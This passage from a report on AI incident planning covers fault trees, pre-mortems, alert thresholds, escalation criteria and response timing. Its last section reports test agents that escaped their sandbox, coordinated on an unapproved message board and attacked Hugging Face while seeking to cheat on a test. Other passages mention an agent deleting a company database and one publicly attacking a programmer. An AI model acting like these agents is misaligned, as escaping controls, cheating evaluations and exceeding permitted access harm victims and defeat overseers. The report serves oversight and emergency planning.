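The invented case is useful for comparing designs, but developers can't use it to estimate how safe a design is, because errors in the inputs multiply. If A, B and C were each three times as likely as the example supposes, the original total would be 27 times as high, or about 0.076. If each were a third as likely, it would be about 0.0001.

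Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because they have records of many similar pumps. Public records of AI incidents are much less informative. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) tried to infer the technical causes of incidents in a public database, and noted that outsiders seldom know the exact causes. They and other specialists labelled the first 41 incidents with each system's goal, its technology and the causes of its failure, and marked about half of the labels as "potential" instead of "known". They recorded an average of nearly four technical causes per incident, which is a reason to look for combinations of causes, though some were educated guesses.

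Better reports alone wouldn't let a planner calculate how often a safeguard fails. She would also need to know how often it worked, and an incident database doesn't record the days when nothing went wrong.

### When every part works

A fault tree is good at finding things that break, but a system can also cause harm when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly for this reason. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, including the commands sent and the information returned. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, given when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or applied for too long or too briefly. Finally, they ask why each of these problems might occur.

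In the invented case, one such command is "stop the agents". The engineer on call might not give it because she thinks another team already has. She might give it while the agents are halfway through updating payment records, and leave the records in a worse state. She might give it too late, or her manager might cancel it as soon as payments look normal. The fault tree contains only "the stop mechanism fails", which covers none of these cases.

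STPA can therefore find causes that a fault tree leaves out, including safeguards that cause harm even when they work as designed. But it produces a long list of causes without probabilities, so players need another way to choose which ones to rehearse. A team with one afternoon could draw a fault tree for the whole failure and use the STPA questions only on the two or three most important commands.

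A bow-tie diagram is easier to read. It has one event in the middle, such as agents acting outside authorised systems, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. Analysts mark the safeguards on the lines that connect them. The left side is much like a fault tree, but the right side shows what responders could still do after the event, such as moving payments to a standby system, so the diagram suits an exercise about response. However, it usually puts each safeguard in its own box, so two safeguards on one line look independent even if the same fault would disable both.

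### Starting from something that happened

Players who struggle to invent causes can start with a real incident and imagine a worse version. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) recommends this for AI. It uses the term "downward counterfactuals" for worse events that could plausibly have happened in the same circumstances, and suggests concentrating on those above an agreed level of harm, such as a death.

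A failed military coup in Gabon arose partly because people wrongly believed that an official video of the president was a deepfake. Players could ask what would have happened if the coup had succeeded, or if the same rumour had spread during a war. They could also ask what would have happened if the coding agent that deleted a company's database had been able to delete the backups too.

Near misses fit well with a fault tree, because a near miss is often a cut set with one event missing. If an agent left its authorised systems and the monitoring missed it, but the stop mechanism worked, players know to examine how the stop mechanism could fail. Sceptical managers are also less likely to dismiss a scenario when most of it has already happened.

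The method works less well for new dangers. Aliman and colleagues warn that records of past incidents show only past patterns, and that people may invent new forms of malice. A worse version of an old incident also tends to have the same cause.

### Choosing a plan without agreed probabilities

Mengesha proposes robust decision making for AI safety policies. Analysts test each plan against hundreds of plausible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. He warns that planners who depend on a single forecast may deadlock over its assumptions or, if they agree on them, become overconfident.

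Suppose the developer in the invented case can afford to halve either the chance of a missed alert or the chance of the shared fault, but its engineers disagree about how likely the shared fault is. One says 3% and another says 10%. If the other numbers stay the same, halving the chance of the shared fault is the better choice whenever that chance is above about 1.8%. Both estimates are above that threshold, so the engineers can agree on the choice without agreeing on the estimate. A full analysis would also vary all the other numbers and check whether the choice still held.

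This makes better use of weak evidence than the formula banks use to find the most plausible failure, because that formula needs a probability for every combination of shocks. But analysts generate the hundreds of futures from a model, so if the model doesn't include a shared fault, none of the futures will either.

### Imagining that it has already happened

The pre-mortem is much quicker than any of these methods. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Harvard Business Review, 2007). A leader explains a plan to the team and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone independently writes down reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They read these out one at a time, starting with the project manager, who later uses the list to improve the plan.

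Much of the value may come from giving people permission to speak. In *The premortem*, Collins recounts one of Klein's examples, a military project to build software for planning air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a team member who had been silent until then pointed out that the software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. A shortcut already existed, but its developers had been reluctant to mention it.

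Klein cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as evidence for the method. According to his article, they found that imagining that an event has already occurred increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Writers on many subjects have since repeated the figure.

Collins reports that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. The first group gave about 30% more reasons. Extra reasons for a failure are useful only if they are good ones, and the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, including whether they were correct.

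The claim has become stronger as people have repeated it. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) drops the word "correctly" but still describes a greater "ability to identify the reasons". *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health paper, states that the technique made people 30% more accurate at identifying future outcomes. That would make it a forecasting method, which is a much larger claim than that it helps people produce a longer list of reasons.

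Players may supply more specific details when they write about a failure as if it had already happened. One possible explanation comes from the psychology paper *Prototypical prospection*, which argues that people picture future events more stereotypically than past ones, partly because real history constrains what they imagine about the past. This explanation may not apply to the exercise, however, because an invented failure has no real history to constrain players.

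Later experiments give better reasons to use pre-mortems. Collins describes a 2016 study by Gallop and Bischoff, who gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks and suggest changes. Some teams used a pre-mortem and others brainstormed. Expert judges, who did not know which method a team had used, more often rated the pre-mortem teams' risks as both creative and plausible. Because the scenario came from a real case, the judges could also check which teams had found the rare and serious risks that people had missed at the time, and the pre-mortem teams did better at this too.

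This study comes closest to showing that a pre-mortem finds true causes, though it used only one scenario and could have had at most 25 teams of that size.

The comparison with other backward methods is less clear. *Improving Planning*, a thesis that reports three experiments, compared the pre-mortem with a worst-case method. Among 72 people who evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced. In another experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons. In the remaining experiment, teams drawn from 52 army cadets planned and carried out short field exercises. They committed fewer fouls, showed less fixation and took no longer with a pre-mortem than with the standard military process.

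A pre-mortem can also encourage people to shift blame away from themselves. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less overconfident, especially compared with people who imagined succeeding. But they were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck, and no more likely to act to improve their results.

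A developer's staff might likewise explain the invented case by blaming clever attackers and a slow regulator. The rule that players stop tracing causes only where someone could act partly corrects this. If a player writes "bad luck", the organiser can ask who could have prepared for it. In AI exercises, a pre-mortem probably works best in the first half-hour, to collect causes that players then fit into a fault tree.

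### When a good story seems too likely

Any method that asks people to explain a disaster may convince them that it is coming. Psychologists have repeatedly found that imagining or explaining a hypothetical event makes people judge it more likely. Similarly, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; a reprint of a classic paper) found that people who were told how an event had ended thought that ending had been more likely all along, whether or not what they were told was true. Being told also changed which earlier facts they considered relevant.

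The same bias may partly explain the pre-mortem's effect on confidence. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had been too confident.

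Adding details like these to a story makes it more convincing, even though the event it describes becomes less likely. A fault tree gives players some protection against being misled, because they can see that each extra condition lowers the probability. In the first version of the invented case, the chance that the agents stray is 0.1. The chance that they stray and nobody reacts is 0.028, and the chance that both happen and the stop mechanism also fails is 0.0028.

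Players can also explain how the same beginning might have ended well. Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs recommend this approach to counter hindsight bias, according to the Kellogg School of Management (2012). They suggest that explaining how other outcomes could have happened makes people less inclined to discard information that doesn't fit their story. In the invented case, even with the shared fault, the safeguards would stop straying agents about 92% of the time. Players who also write a version where the safeguards succeed have to work out which one stopped the agents.

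The bias does the most damage when a board uses the story to set a budget. In a rehearsal, players may need to believe in the failure for an hour to take their decisions seriously. Organisers can reduce the damage by having people who did not write the story estimate the probabilities, as Carpenter and colleagues propose for insurers.

### Routes that nobody listed

A fault tree contains only the causes somebody thought of. The first version of the invented case had no shared fault, and the arithmetic did not reveal the omission. People are poor at noticing missing branches. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that would not start. When the researchers removed several main branches, people gave only slightly more weight to the branch for all other problems.

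Using more than one method helps, because in *Improving Planning* the pre-mortem and the worst-case method produced different kinds of reasons even when they produced similar numbers. Players can also put safeguards at points that many routes to the failure share. They may never list every way an agent could come to act outside authorised systems, but a stop mechanism that doesn't depend on the cause could work against the ways they missed.

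Statisticians can estimate how much is missing with the Good-Turing estimate, published in 1953. The method began with questions such as how likely the next animal a naturalist sees is to belong to a species she has not yet seen. It divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of sightings. If a developer has tested an agent in 2,000 sessions and seen ten kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 10/2,000, or 0.5%. When many kinds of failure have appeared only once, others are probably still to come.

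A developer that checks this estimate after every session might stop at a lucky moment, when the number happens to be low. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper bound that allows for repeated checking. Let R be the chance that the next session shows a kind of failure not seen before. The developer chooses a tolerance ε and an acceptable chance of error α, and keeps testing until the bound falls below ε. If T is the session at which it stops, the method guarantees that

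P(R at T < ε) ≥ 1 − α.

With ε at 0.001 and α at 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the developer stops only once the risk of a new kind of failure in the next session is below 1 in 1,000. The developer can decide what counts as new. For example, Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not deal with it, a definition that would suit a backward-working exercise well. On records of people using coding agents, their bound was tighter than a simple Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks.

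This partly answers the objection, because it lets a developer bound the chance of an unfamiliar failure without first listing the possible failures. But the bound doesn't limit how bad a failure is. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per session and customers run a million sessions a day, there could be about 100 unfamiliar failures on the first day. Most might be trivial, but one might start the invented case. Rare failures also take a long time to find. A kind of failure that occurs on average once in 10,000 sessions has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 tests.

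The guarantee also depends on how closely the tests match real use. Li and colleagues can adjust for a known difference between the two, but not for an unforeseen one, such as a new method of attack. The method treats sessions as independent, so it may miss failures that arise only when many agents interact. A person or an automated judge also has to recognise each failure.

Organisers can at least add a branch to the tree for causes that nobody has identified, and use such a bound to keep its probability above zero. They can't write a detailed scenario for that branch, but they can give players one in which the cause stays unknown throughout. The players then have to find responses that work without a diagnosis, such as cutting off the agents' access to payments and running the network by hand.

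## Thresholds that start the response

In the invented case, the failure state is complete after 24 hours without payments. A developer that waits until then to act can limit what happens next but can't prevent the failure. The extra limits have the same drawback, since nobody should wait for a tenth serious injury before looking for the agents. A limit on harm defines what the response must prevent. To start it in time, planners need trigger thresholds based on events that come before the harm, some of which are already in the fault tree.

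### From causes to signals

"Agents act outside authorised systems" is too general to monitor directly, so planners need a signal that an engineer can see, such as an agent's account logging in to a machine that isn't on the approved list. Each event needs a signal like this and a named person who decides what to do about it. The signals, times and roles in this table are invented.

| Event on the fault tree | Signal | Who decides |
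|---|---|---|
| Agents act outside authorised systems | An agent's account logs in to a machine that is not on the approved list | Engineer on call |
| The monitoring raises no alert | The monitoring misses a harmless test action that staff planted | Head of security |
| Staff ignore an alert | Nobody has acknowledged an alert after ten minutes | Duty manager |
| The stop mechanism fails | An agent is still active two minutes after a stop order | Chief technology officer |
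| A shared fault disables both safeguards | The activity log that both depend on stops updating | Engineer on call |

A lack of alerts could mean that nothing happened or that the monitoring missed something, so staff have to plant test actions and check that the alerts arrive.

Each decision-maker needs the authority to act without asking anyone else. Each also needs a deputy, because a chief technology officer may be on a plane. They also have to be able to see the signal. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a developer may be the first to notice that someone has stolen a model's weights, but is unlikely to see the harm that follows. In the invented case, the network's operator sees the harm when payments stop, but can't tell whether agents are responsible. Each company therefore needs its own thresholds, and should be obliged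 to call the other company when one is met.

### How many false alarms to accept

An unfamiliar login may come from a straying AI agent or from an engineer who forgot to update the approved list. The decision-maker needs to know how sure to be before acting, and one rule sets that threshold without assigning a value to the harm.

Suppose an organisation will accept k false alarms for each real emergency it catches, and let p be the probability that an alert is real. If the organisation acts on many alerts with that probability, it will have (1 − p)/p false alarms for each real emergency. This is less than k whenever

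p > 1/(1 + k).

An organisation that accepts 19 false alarms should therefore act when the probability exceeds 1/20, or 5%.

To find p, the organisation needs to know how common real emergencies are and how good the signal is. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the unusual events its engineers look at is the start of a real emergency. The signal appears in 90% of real cases and in 1% of the others. Then

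p = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.083,

or about 8%, so the organisation acts. It will usually be wrong. About 11 of every 12 alerts will be false, because harmless events are so much more common than emergencies that even 1% of them outnumber the real cases.

The answer is sensitive to the inputs.

| Change to the example | Probability that the alert is real | Act at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
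| None | 8.3% | Yes |
| One event in 5,000 is real, instead of one in 1,000 | 1.8% | No |
| The signal appears in 3% of harmless events, instead of 1% | 2.9% | No |
| A second, independent signal of the same quality also appears | 89% | Yes |

Nobody has good figures for how often unusual behaviour by AI agents turns into an emergency, but the organisation doesn't need an exact figure to decide whether to act. It should respond to this signal if at least one event in about 1,700 is a real emergency, so engineers whose estimates range from one in 500 to one in 1,500 can agree to respond.

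The value of k should depend on the response. Pausing one group of agents for an hour causes little disruption, so 19 false alarms may be tolerable. For shutting down a cloud region that hospitals also use, the organisation might accept only one false alarm, which puts the threshold at 50%. In the example, the first signal would justify the pause, but the shutdown would require both. Planners have to check that the signals are independent, because two alerts from the same faulty log provide little more evidence than one.

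The rule also depends on the response stopping every emergency that is caught. If the response works only half the time, and the organisation accepts 19 false alarms for each emergency it stops, the threshold rises to 9.5%, so the 8% alert is no longer enough to start the response. A more reliable response therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence.

The choice of k is still a value judgement and depends on who makes it. A developer loses customers with every unnecessary pause, while most of the harm from a missed emergency would fall on other people. A developer left to choose k alone will therefore probably accept fewer false alarms than the public would want.

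Accepting more false alarms may be justified when the harm could be permanent. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, borrow an idea from environmental economics: if an action might cause permanent damage and better information is on its way, keeping one's options open has a value of its own. They would rate a new incident by the most permanent harm that the first reports don't rule out, then revise the rating as evidence arrives. This is sensible for a possible theft of model weights, which nobody can reverse. But the first reports may rule out very little, so responders could give most incidents a high rating. Some responses also do permanent damage, such as stopping agents halfway through an update to payment records.

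### Thresholds on what a model can do

The best-known thresholds in AI concern a model's abilities. METR compared 12 developers' safety policies in March 2025 and found that nine contained capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. Eight policies set conditions for halting deployment, and seven set conditions for halting development.

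One of Anthropic's thresholds was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its testers compared what such people could do with the model and with the online resources available in 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. OpenAI used a scale from "low" to "critical". It could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Some developers relied heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they were more flexible. All 12 policies provided for updates, so current requirements may differ.

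A Chinese framework adds an earlier warning. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published it in July 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. A model that approaches the framework's "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight before work proceeds, and crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing the model.

Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require policies of this kind as part of emergency preparedness, but they compare the policies to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The comparison is a good one because a capability threshold concerns what a model could do, while responders need to know what it is doing. A model might run for years without incident after crossing several thresholds, and one that has crossed none could still cause the invented case if somebody gave it access to the wrong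 system.

Capability thresholds can still help responders set their other thresholds. Suppose a developer releases a more capable model, and its engineers judge that the share of unusual events that are real emergencies has risen from one in 5,000 to one in 1,000. The chance that the same alert is real then rises from 1.8% to 8.3%, so staff should now act on an alert they were right to ignore before the release.

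### Any event that weakens a claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes using a safety case to define an incident. Before releasing a frontier system in the United States, a developer would write a "national security case" setting out why the system poses no unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate containment.

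In Ortega's example, a developer has claimed that its system can't meaningfully help a technically skilled person who is not a cyber expert to intercept communications within critical infrastructure. The developer then discovers that the system is coaching an attacker to do this at an electricity substation. The claim is false, so the developer must report the event, whether or not the attack has caused a power cut.

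Ortega argues that this is easier to apply than the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" harms such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. If a system is about to strengthen an attack on a water treatment plant, the staff on duty may know too little about water treatment to judge which harms are plausible. Under his proposal, they would have done much of that thinking before release.

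The definition would work well for the invented case. The developer might claim that it can stop every agent within two minutes. If an agent then kept running for three minutes in a routine test, this would count as an incident before anyone had missed a payment.

But the developer writes the claims, and the fewer it makes, the fewer incidents it has to report. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case and insist on broad claims, for example that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A broad claim is harder to evade, but staff then have to judge what is "unacceptable", which is no easier than judging what is plausible. The best arrangement is probably a few broad claims that the agency requires, with specific, testable claims beneath them.

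Ortega also does not say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. Almost any odd event weakens one slightly, but the false-alarm rule could supply a standard. An event would count as weakening a claim if it raised the probability that the claim is false above 1/(1 + k), where the agency chooses k. Reporting is a small burden, so k could be much higher than 19 for a report.

### Emergency levels at nuclear plants

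American nuclear plants must report many events that come nowhere near causing harm. Ortega cites a plant in Connecticut that notified the regulator in 2024 because its secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor was about to melt down.

The plants use emergency action levels to start an emergency response. These are conditions set in advance, such as an instrument reading, that place an event in one of four classes: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Staff must be able to declare the emergency within 15 minutes after the evidence is available, and then have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced the four classes after the Three Mile Island accident. Ortega notes that the governor took about 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation in that accident.

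Many of the levels depend on three barriers between the radioactive fuel and the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the cooling system and the containment building. In the usual scheme, damage to either of the first two is an alert. If any two barriers are lost or threatened, it is a site area emergency. If two are lost and the third is lost or threatened, it is a general emergency. Operators check the barriers and declare the matching class, without needing to estimate how many people might be harmed or know what caused the damage.

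An AI developer could copy this by counting the safeguards that still work. In the invented case, these are the monitoring, the stop mechanism and the payments network's own defences. The developer might bring in extra staff if one safeguard fails and be required to call the network's operator if two fail, even if no agent has strayed. The shared fault disables two at once, so the developer would go straight to the higher level.

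Emergency action levels are a good model for how to write a threshold, but AI developers would still have to build some of the instruments that show when one has been crossed. Engineers know the physics of a reactor and can measure its temperature and pressure, while an AI developer has much less reliable ways of telling whether its monitoring still works, especially if its agents can recognise a test.

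### When to call other countries

Gomez and colleagues developed a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Assessors work through eight criteria in order.

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military uses, for example.
3. Has an AI system given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, have the weights of a dangerous model escaped without confirmed containment, or does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down?
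4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. Has the harm in any one category reached the top two levels of a five-level severity scale?
6. Is international coordination needed because the incident is spreading across borders?
7. Will permanent harm in one country have consequences in others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems may share?

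There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. If the third criterion is met, the outcome is "escalate", even before anyone has confirmed any harm. Similarly, countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox.

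Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Severe harm in several countries |
| Users made sexualised deepfakes with xAI's Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | A pattern that crossed borders |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | A pattern that crossed borders, with deaths |
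| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news | Escalate | A pattern of severe harm |
| A linked network seeded the web with disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm that is hard to reverse |
| Researchers found an exposed database of AI agents' credentials | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | A hazard that could grow |
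| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No established link to AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which investigators could trace what the AI system had done, such as the spying campaign. It worked less well on harm that accumulates. A single deepfake might rate only two or three out of five for severity, but there were millions. Grouping them helped, though Gomez and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the result. They say in one place that the combined harm passed the severity test, but in another that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level four in any category, and that both escalated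 because they crossed borders. Both incidents rated three in several categories, and the framework has no way to combine those ratings.

It is also hard to set a threshold for harm that never stops. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that is enough to escalate, the threshold will always be met. Gomez and colleagues suggest responding to an unusual rise instead, as banks do with fraud losses. This would require developers to agree on what they are counting and to measure it continuously. It would also treat the present level as normal, even if that level is already too high.

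Cases were also hard to assess when AI's causal role was unclear. Nobody can say whether one distressed user would have been well without a chatbot. In the ricin case, the public evidence did not establish whether the suspect had used AI at all, so the assessors discarded the case. If AI help had been confirmed, the case would have been escalated immediately. The criteria call for more investigation when confidence is low, but none of the three outcomes is to wait, and Gomez and colleagues raise the possibility of adding one.

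In other cases, no single organisation had the necessary data. Three of the four incidents in the Russian campaign left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and auditors connected the incidents, sometimes years later, but the framework links incidents only if they occur within 30 to 90 days of each other. Developers would not have found this pattern even if they had all shared their data.

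In the school shooting, a threshold already existed. According to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI had closed the user's account for violent activity, but the case had not met its internal threshold for contacting the police, a credible and imminent risk. Judging whether that threshold was too high would require knowing how many similar accounts belonged to people who harmed nobody, and how many of those people the company should have been willing to report for each attack prevented.

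The test has a similar gap. Gomez and colleagues chose ten notable incidents and judged the results themselves, and they accept that other assessors might have decided differently. Without a large sample of harmless events, they can't estimate how often the framework would raise a false alarm. In their detailed walkthroughs, no incident escalated through the third criterion either, so the test provides little evidence about the trigger that matters most for a catastrophe.

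That criterion would still be the most useful one in the invented case. It depends on whether the developer has a confirmed ability to intervene, so the developer has to show that it is in control. The developer could lack that confirmed ability within minutes of a failed stop order, almost a day before the failure state.

### Declaring a loss of control

In July 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation either. Somani and colleagues also reported that early signs were harder to detect because people did not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best.

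Later work has partly supplied the missing threshold. Gomez and colleagues' third criterion could serve as one, but it is a research proposal and obliges nobody to act. China's guidelines on generative AI emergencies, updated in September 2025, set four severity levels and describe a response from prevention to recovery. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese measures mainly address harmful content and security, and rarely catastrophic risk. Another gap is the lack of cross-company triggers, which Mengesha criticised in 2026.

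The new laws and codes mostly set deadlines for reports. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York generally allows 72 hours. The EU's code of practice allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In the invented case, if the two days began when payments stopped, a developer could report on time and still be a full day too late to prevent the failure. These deadlines are reasonable for investigating an incident, but an emergency response needs a deadline closer to the nuclear plants' 15 minutes.

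### Keeping to the threshold

People can get around a threshold without openly breaking it. If the response starts when an alert goes unacknowledged, a tired engineer can acknowledge every alert without reading it. If it starts at a certain test score, the developer can choose an easier test. People can also reinterpret vague wording, especially the night before a launch, when they may decide that "significantly assist" requires more than the policy intended. Gomez and colleagues note that developers hold nearly all the early evidence of most types of incident and have the least incentive to report it.

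False alarms also give managers a reasonable-sounding argument for raising a threshold. With the 8% alert, there is a 42% chance that the first ten alerts will all be false, even if the signal works as planned. The organisation can prepare for this by writing down in advance how many false alarms it expects, and by reviewing the threshold only on fixed dates, with enough cases to tell whether the signal is faulty or the false alarms were chance.

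Competition adds to the pressure. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. A clause like this addresses the risk that a careful company could lose its customers to a careless one without making anyone safer, but it also gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's thresholds.

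Developers write their own thresholds, and the law only partly constrains them. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York has a similar rule, with fines for ignoring it. A developer that writes a strict threshold therefore takes on more legal risk than one that writes a vague threshold. Nuclear plants have less freedom, because they need the regulator's approval to replace their whole scheme of emergency action levels. Ortega's proposed agency would have a comparable power to order developers to strengthen their safeguards after an incident.

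Until a regulator has that power, contracts could partly substitute for it. In the invented case, the operator of the payments network could insist on the right to cut off the developer's agents as soon as a stop order fails, whatever the developer thinks is happening. The operator would have less reason to hesitate, since it would lose the agents for only a few hours in a false alarm but could lose the network if it missed an emergency. It might cut them off too readily, so the contract should define the signal precisely and give the developer a quick way to show that the alarm was false.

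## Ordering the response against the clock

To turn a response sequence into a timetable, planners also need to know which actions must finish before others can start. They then subtract the duration of the longest chain of dependent actions from the moment of failure to get the latest time the response can begin.

In the invented case, the failure state is complete 24 hours after the last payment went through. The durations are invented too. The developer takes 6 hours to confirm that its agents are the source of the outage, 2 hours to decide what to do, and 3 hours to stop the agents and revoke their access. The network's operator then takes 10 hours to restore payments.

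| Action in the invented case | Duration | Latest start | Latest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the source | 6 hours | Hour 3 | Hour 9 |
| Decide | 2 hours | Hour 9 | Hour 11 |
| Stop the agents and revoke their access | 3 hours | Hour 11 | Hour 14 |
| Restore the network | 10 hours | Hour 14 | Hour 24 |

The four actions take 21 of the 24 hours, which leaves three hours to notice the problem. The operator will know within minutes that payments have stopped. But it can't see whether agents are responsible, so it may spend most of that time working out that it should call the developer.

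If the decision takes 8 hours instead of 2, because the chief executive is on a flight and the lawyers want to know who will pay for the damage, the plan takes 27 hours. To finish by hour 24, the developer would have to begin confirming the source three hours before the outage. It could do that only if an earlier signal, such as an agent logging in to an unapproved machine, had already triggered the response.

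Restoring payments prevents the failure state even if some agents are still running on machines that nobody can find. Restoring them is safe only if the network rejects every password and key the agents hold. The 3 hours therefore have to be enough time to revoke any credentials the agents could have copied, as well as those for their own accounts.

### Shortening the longest chain

Some actions can run at the same time. If an action takes d hours and the action that depends on it must start by hour s, the first must start by hour s − d. If several actions depend on it, s is the earliest of their latest start times. Project managers call the longest chain of dependent actions the critical path, and responders can finish sooner only by shortening it.

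Suppose staff need 4 hours to copy the agents' logs and must finish before anyone stops the agents, because stopping them may erase part of the record. If somebody copies the logs during the 8 hours in which others confirm the source and decide, the copying delays nothing. If nobody thinks of it until after the decision, it adds 4 hours to the chain, and the plan takes 25 hours, one hour too long.

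Deciding in advance saves more time. Suppose the developer has authorised its on-call engineer to stop the agents on suspicion. She can do this in 3 hours while her colleagues spend 6 confirming the source, and the operator can start restoring the network once both have finished. Restoration takes 10 hours, so the chain now takes 16, which leaves 8 hours to notice the incident. A faster stop mechanism might limit the damage, but it wouldn't bring payments back sooner, because the operator would still be waiting for confirmation. The drawback of stopping agents on suspicion is that the engineer will sometimes stop ones that were doing nothing wrong.

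Plans also need room for delays. Suppose the team notices after one hour, so the 21-hour plan has 2 hours to spare, and each action has a 20% chance of taking half as long again. An overrun in confirming the source adds 3 hours and one in restoring the network adds 5, so either is enough to miss the deadline. Overruns in deciding and in stopping the agents add 1 hour and 1.5 hours, so they cause a failure only if both happen. If the overruns are independent, the chance that the plan works is

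0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.61.

At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, all four actions might overrun together. A plan that works on most weekdays could then fail on most weekends, so planners should use the durations they expect on a bad night.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides some real durations. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

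| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an alert, staff on call trace unusual activity to a test but advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests on a rebuilt service |
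| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

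Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the attack but not OpenAI's response, so their work can't confirm OpenAI's account of when staff saw each warning or why they acted as they did. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay them, but gave them computing credits and could remove confidential details from their report.

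OpenAI's staff did not end the attack. Many of the agents' runs finished at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

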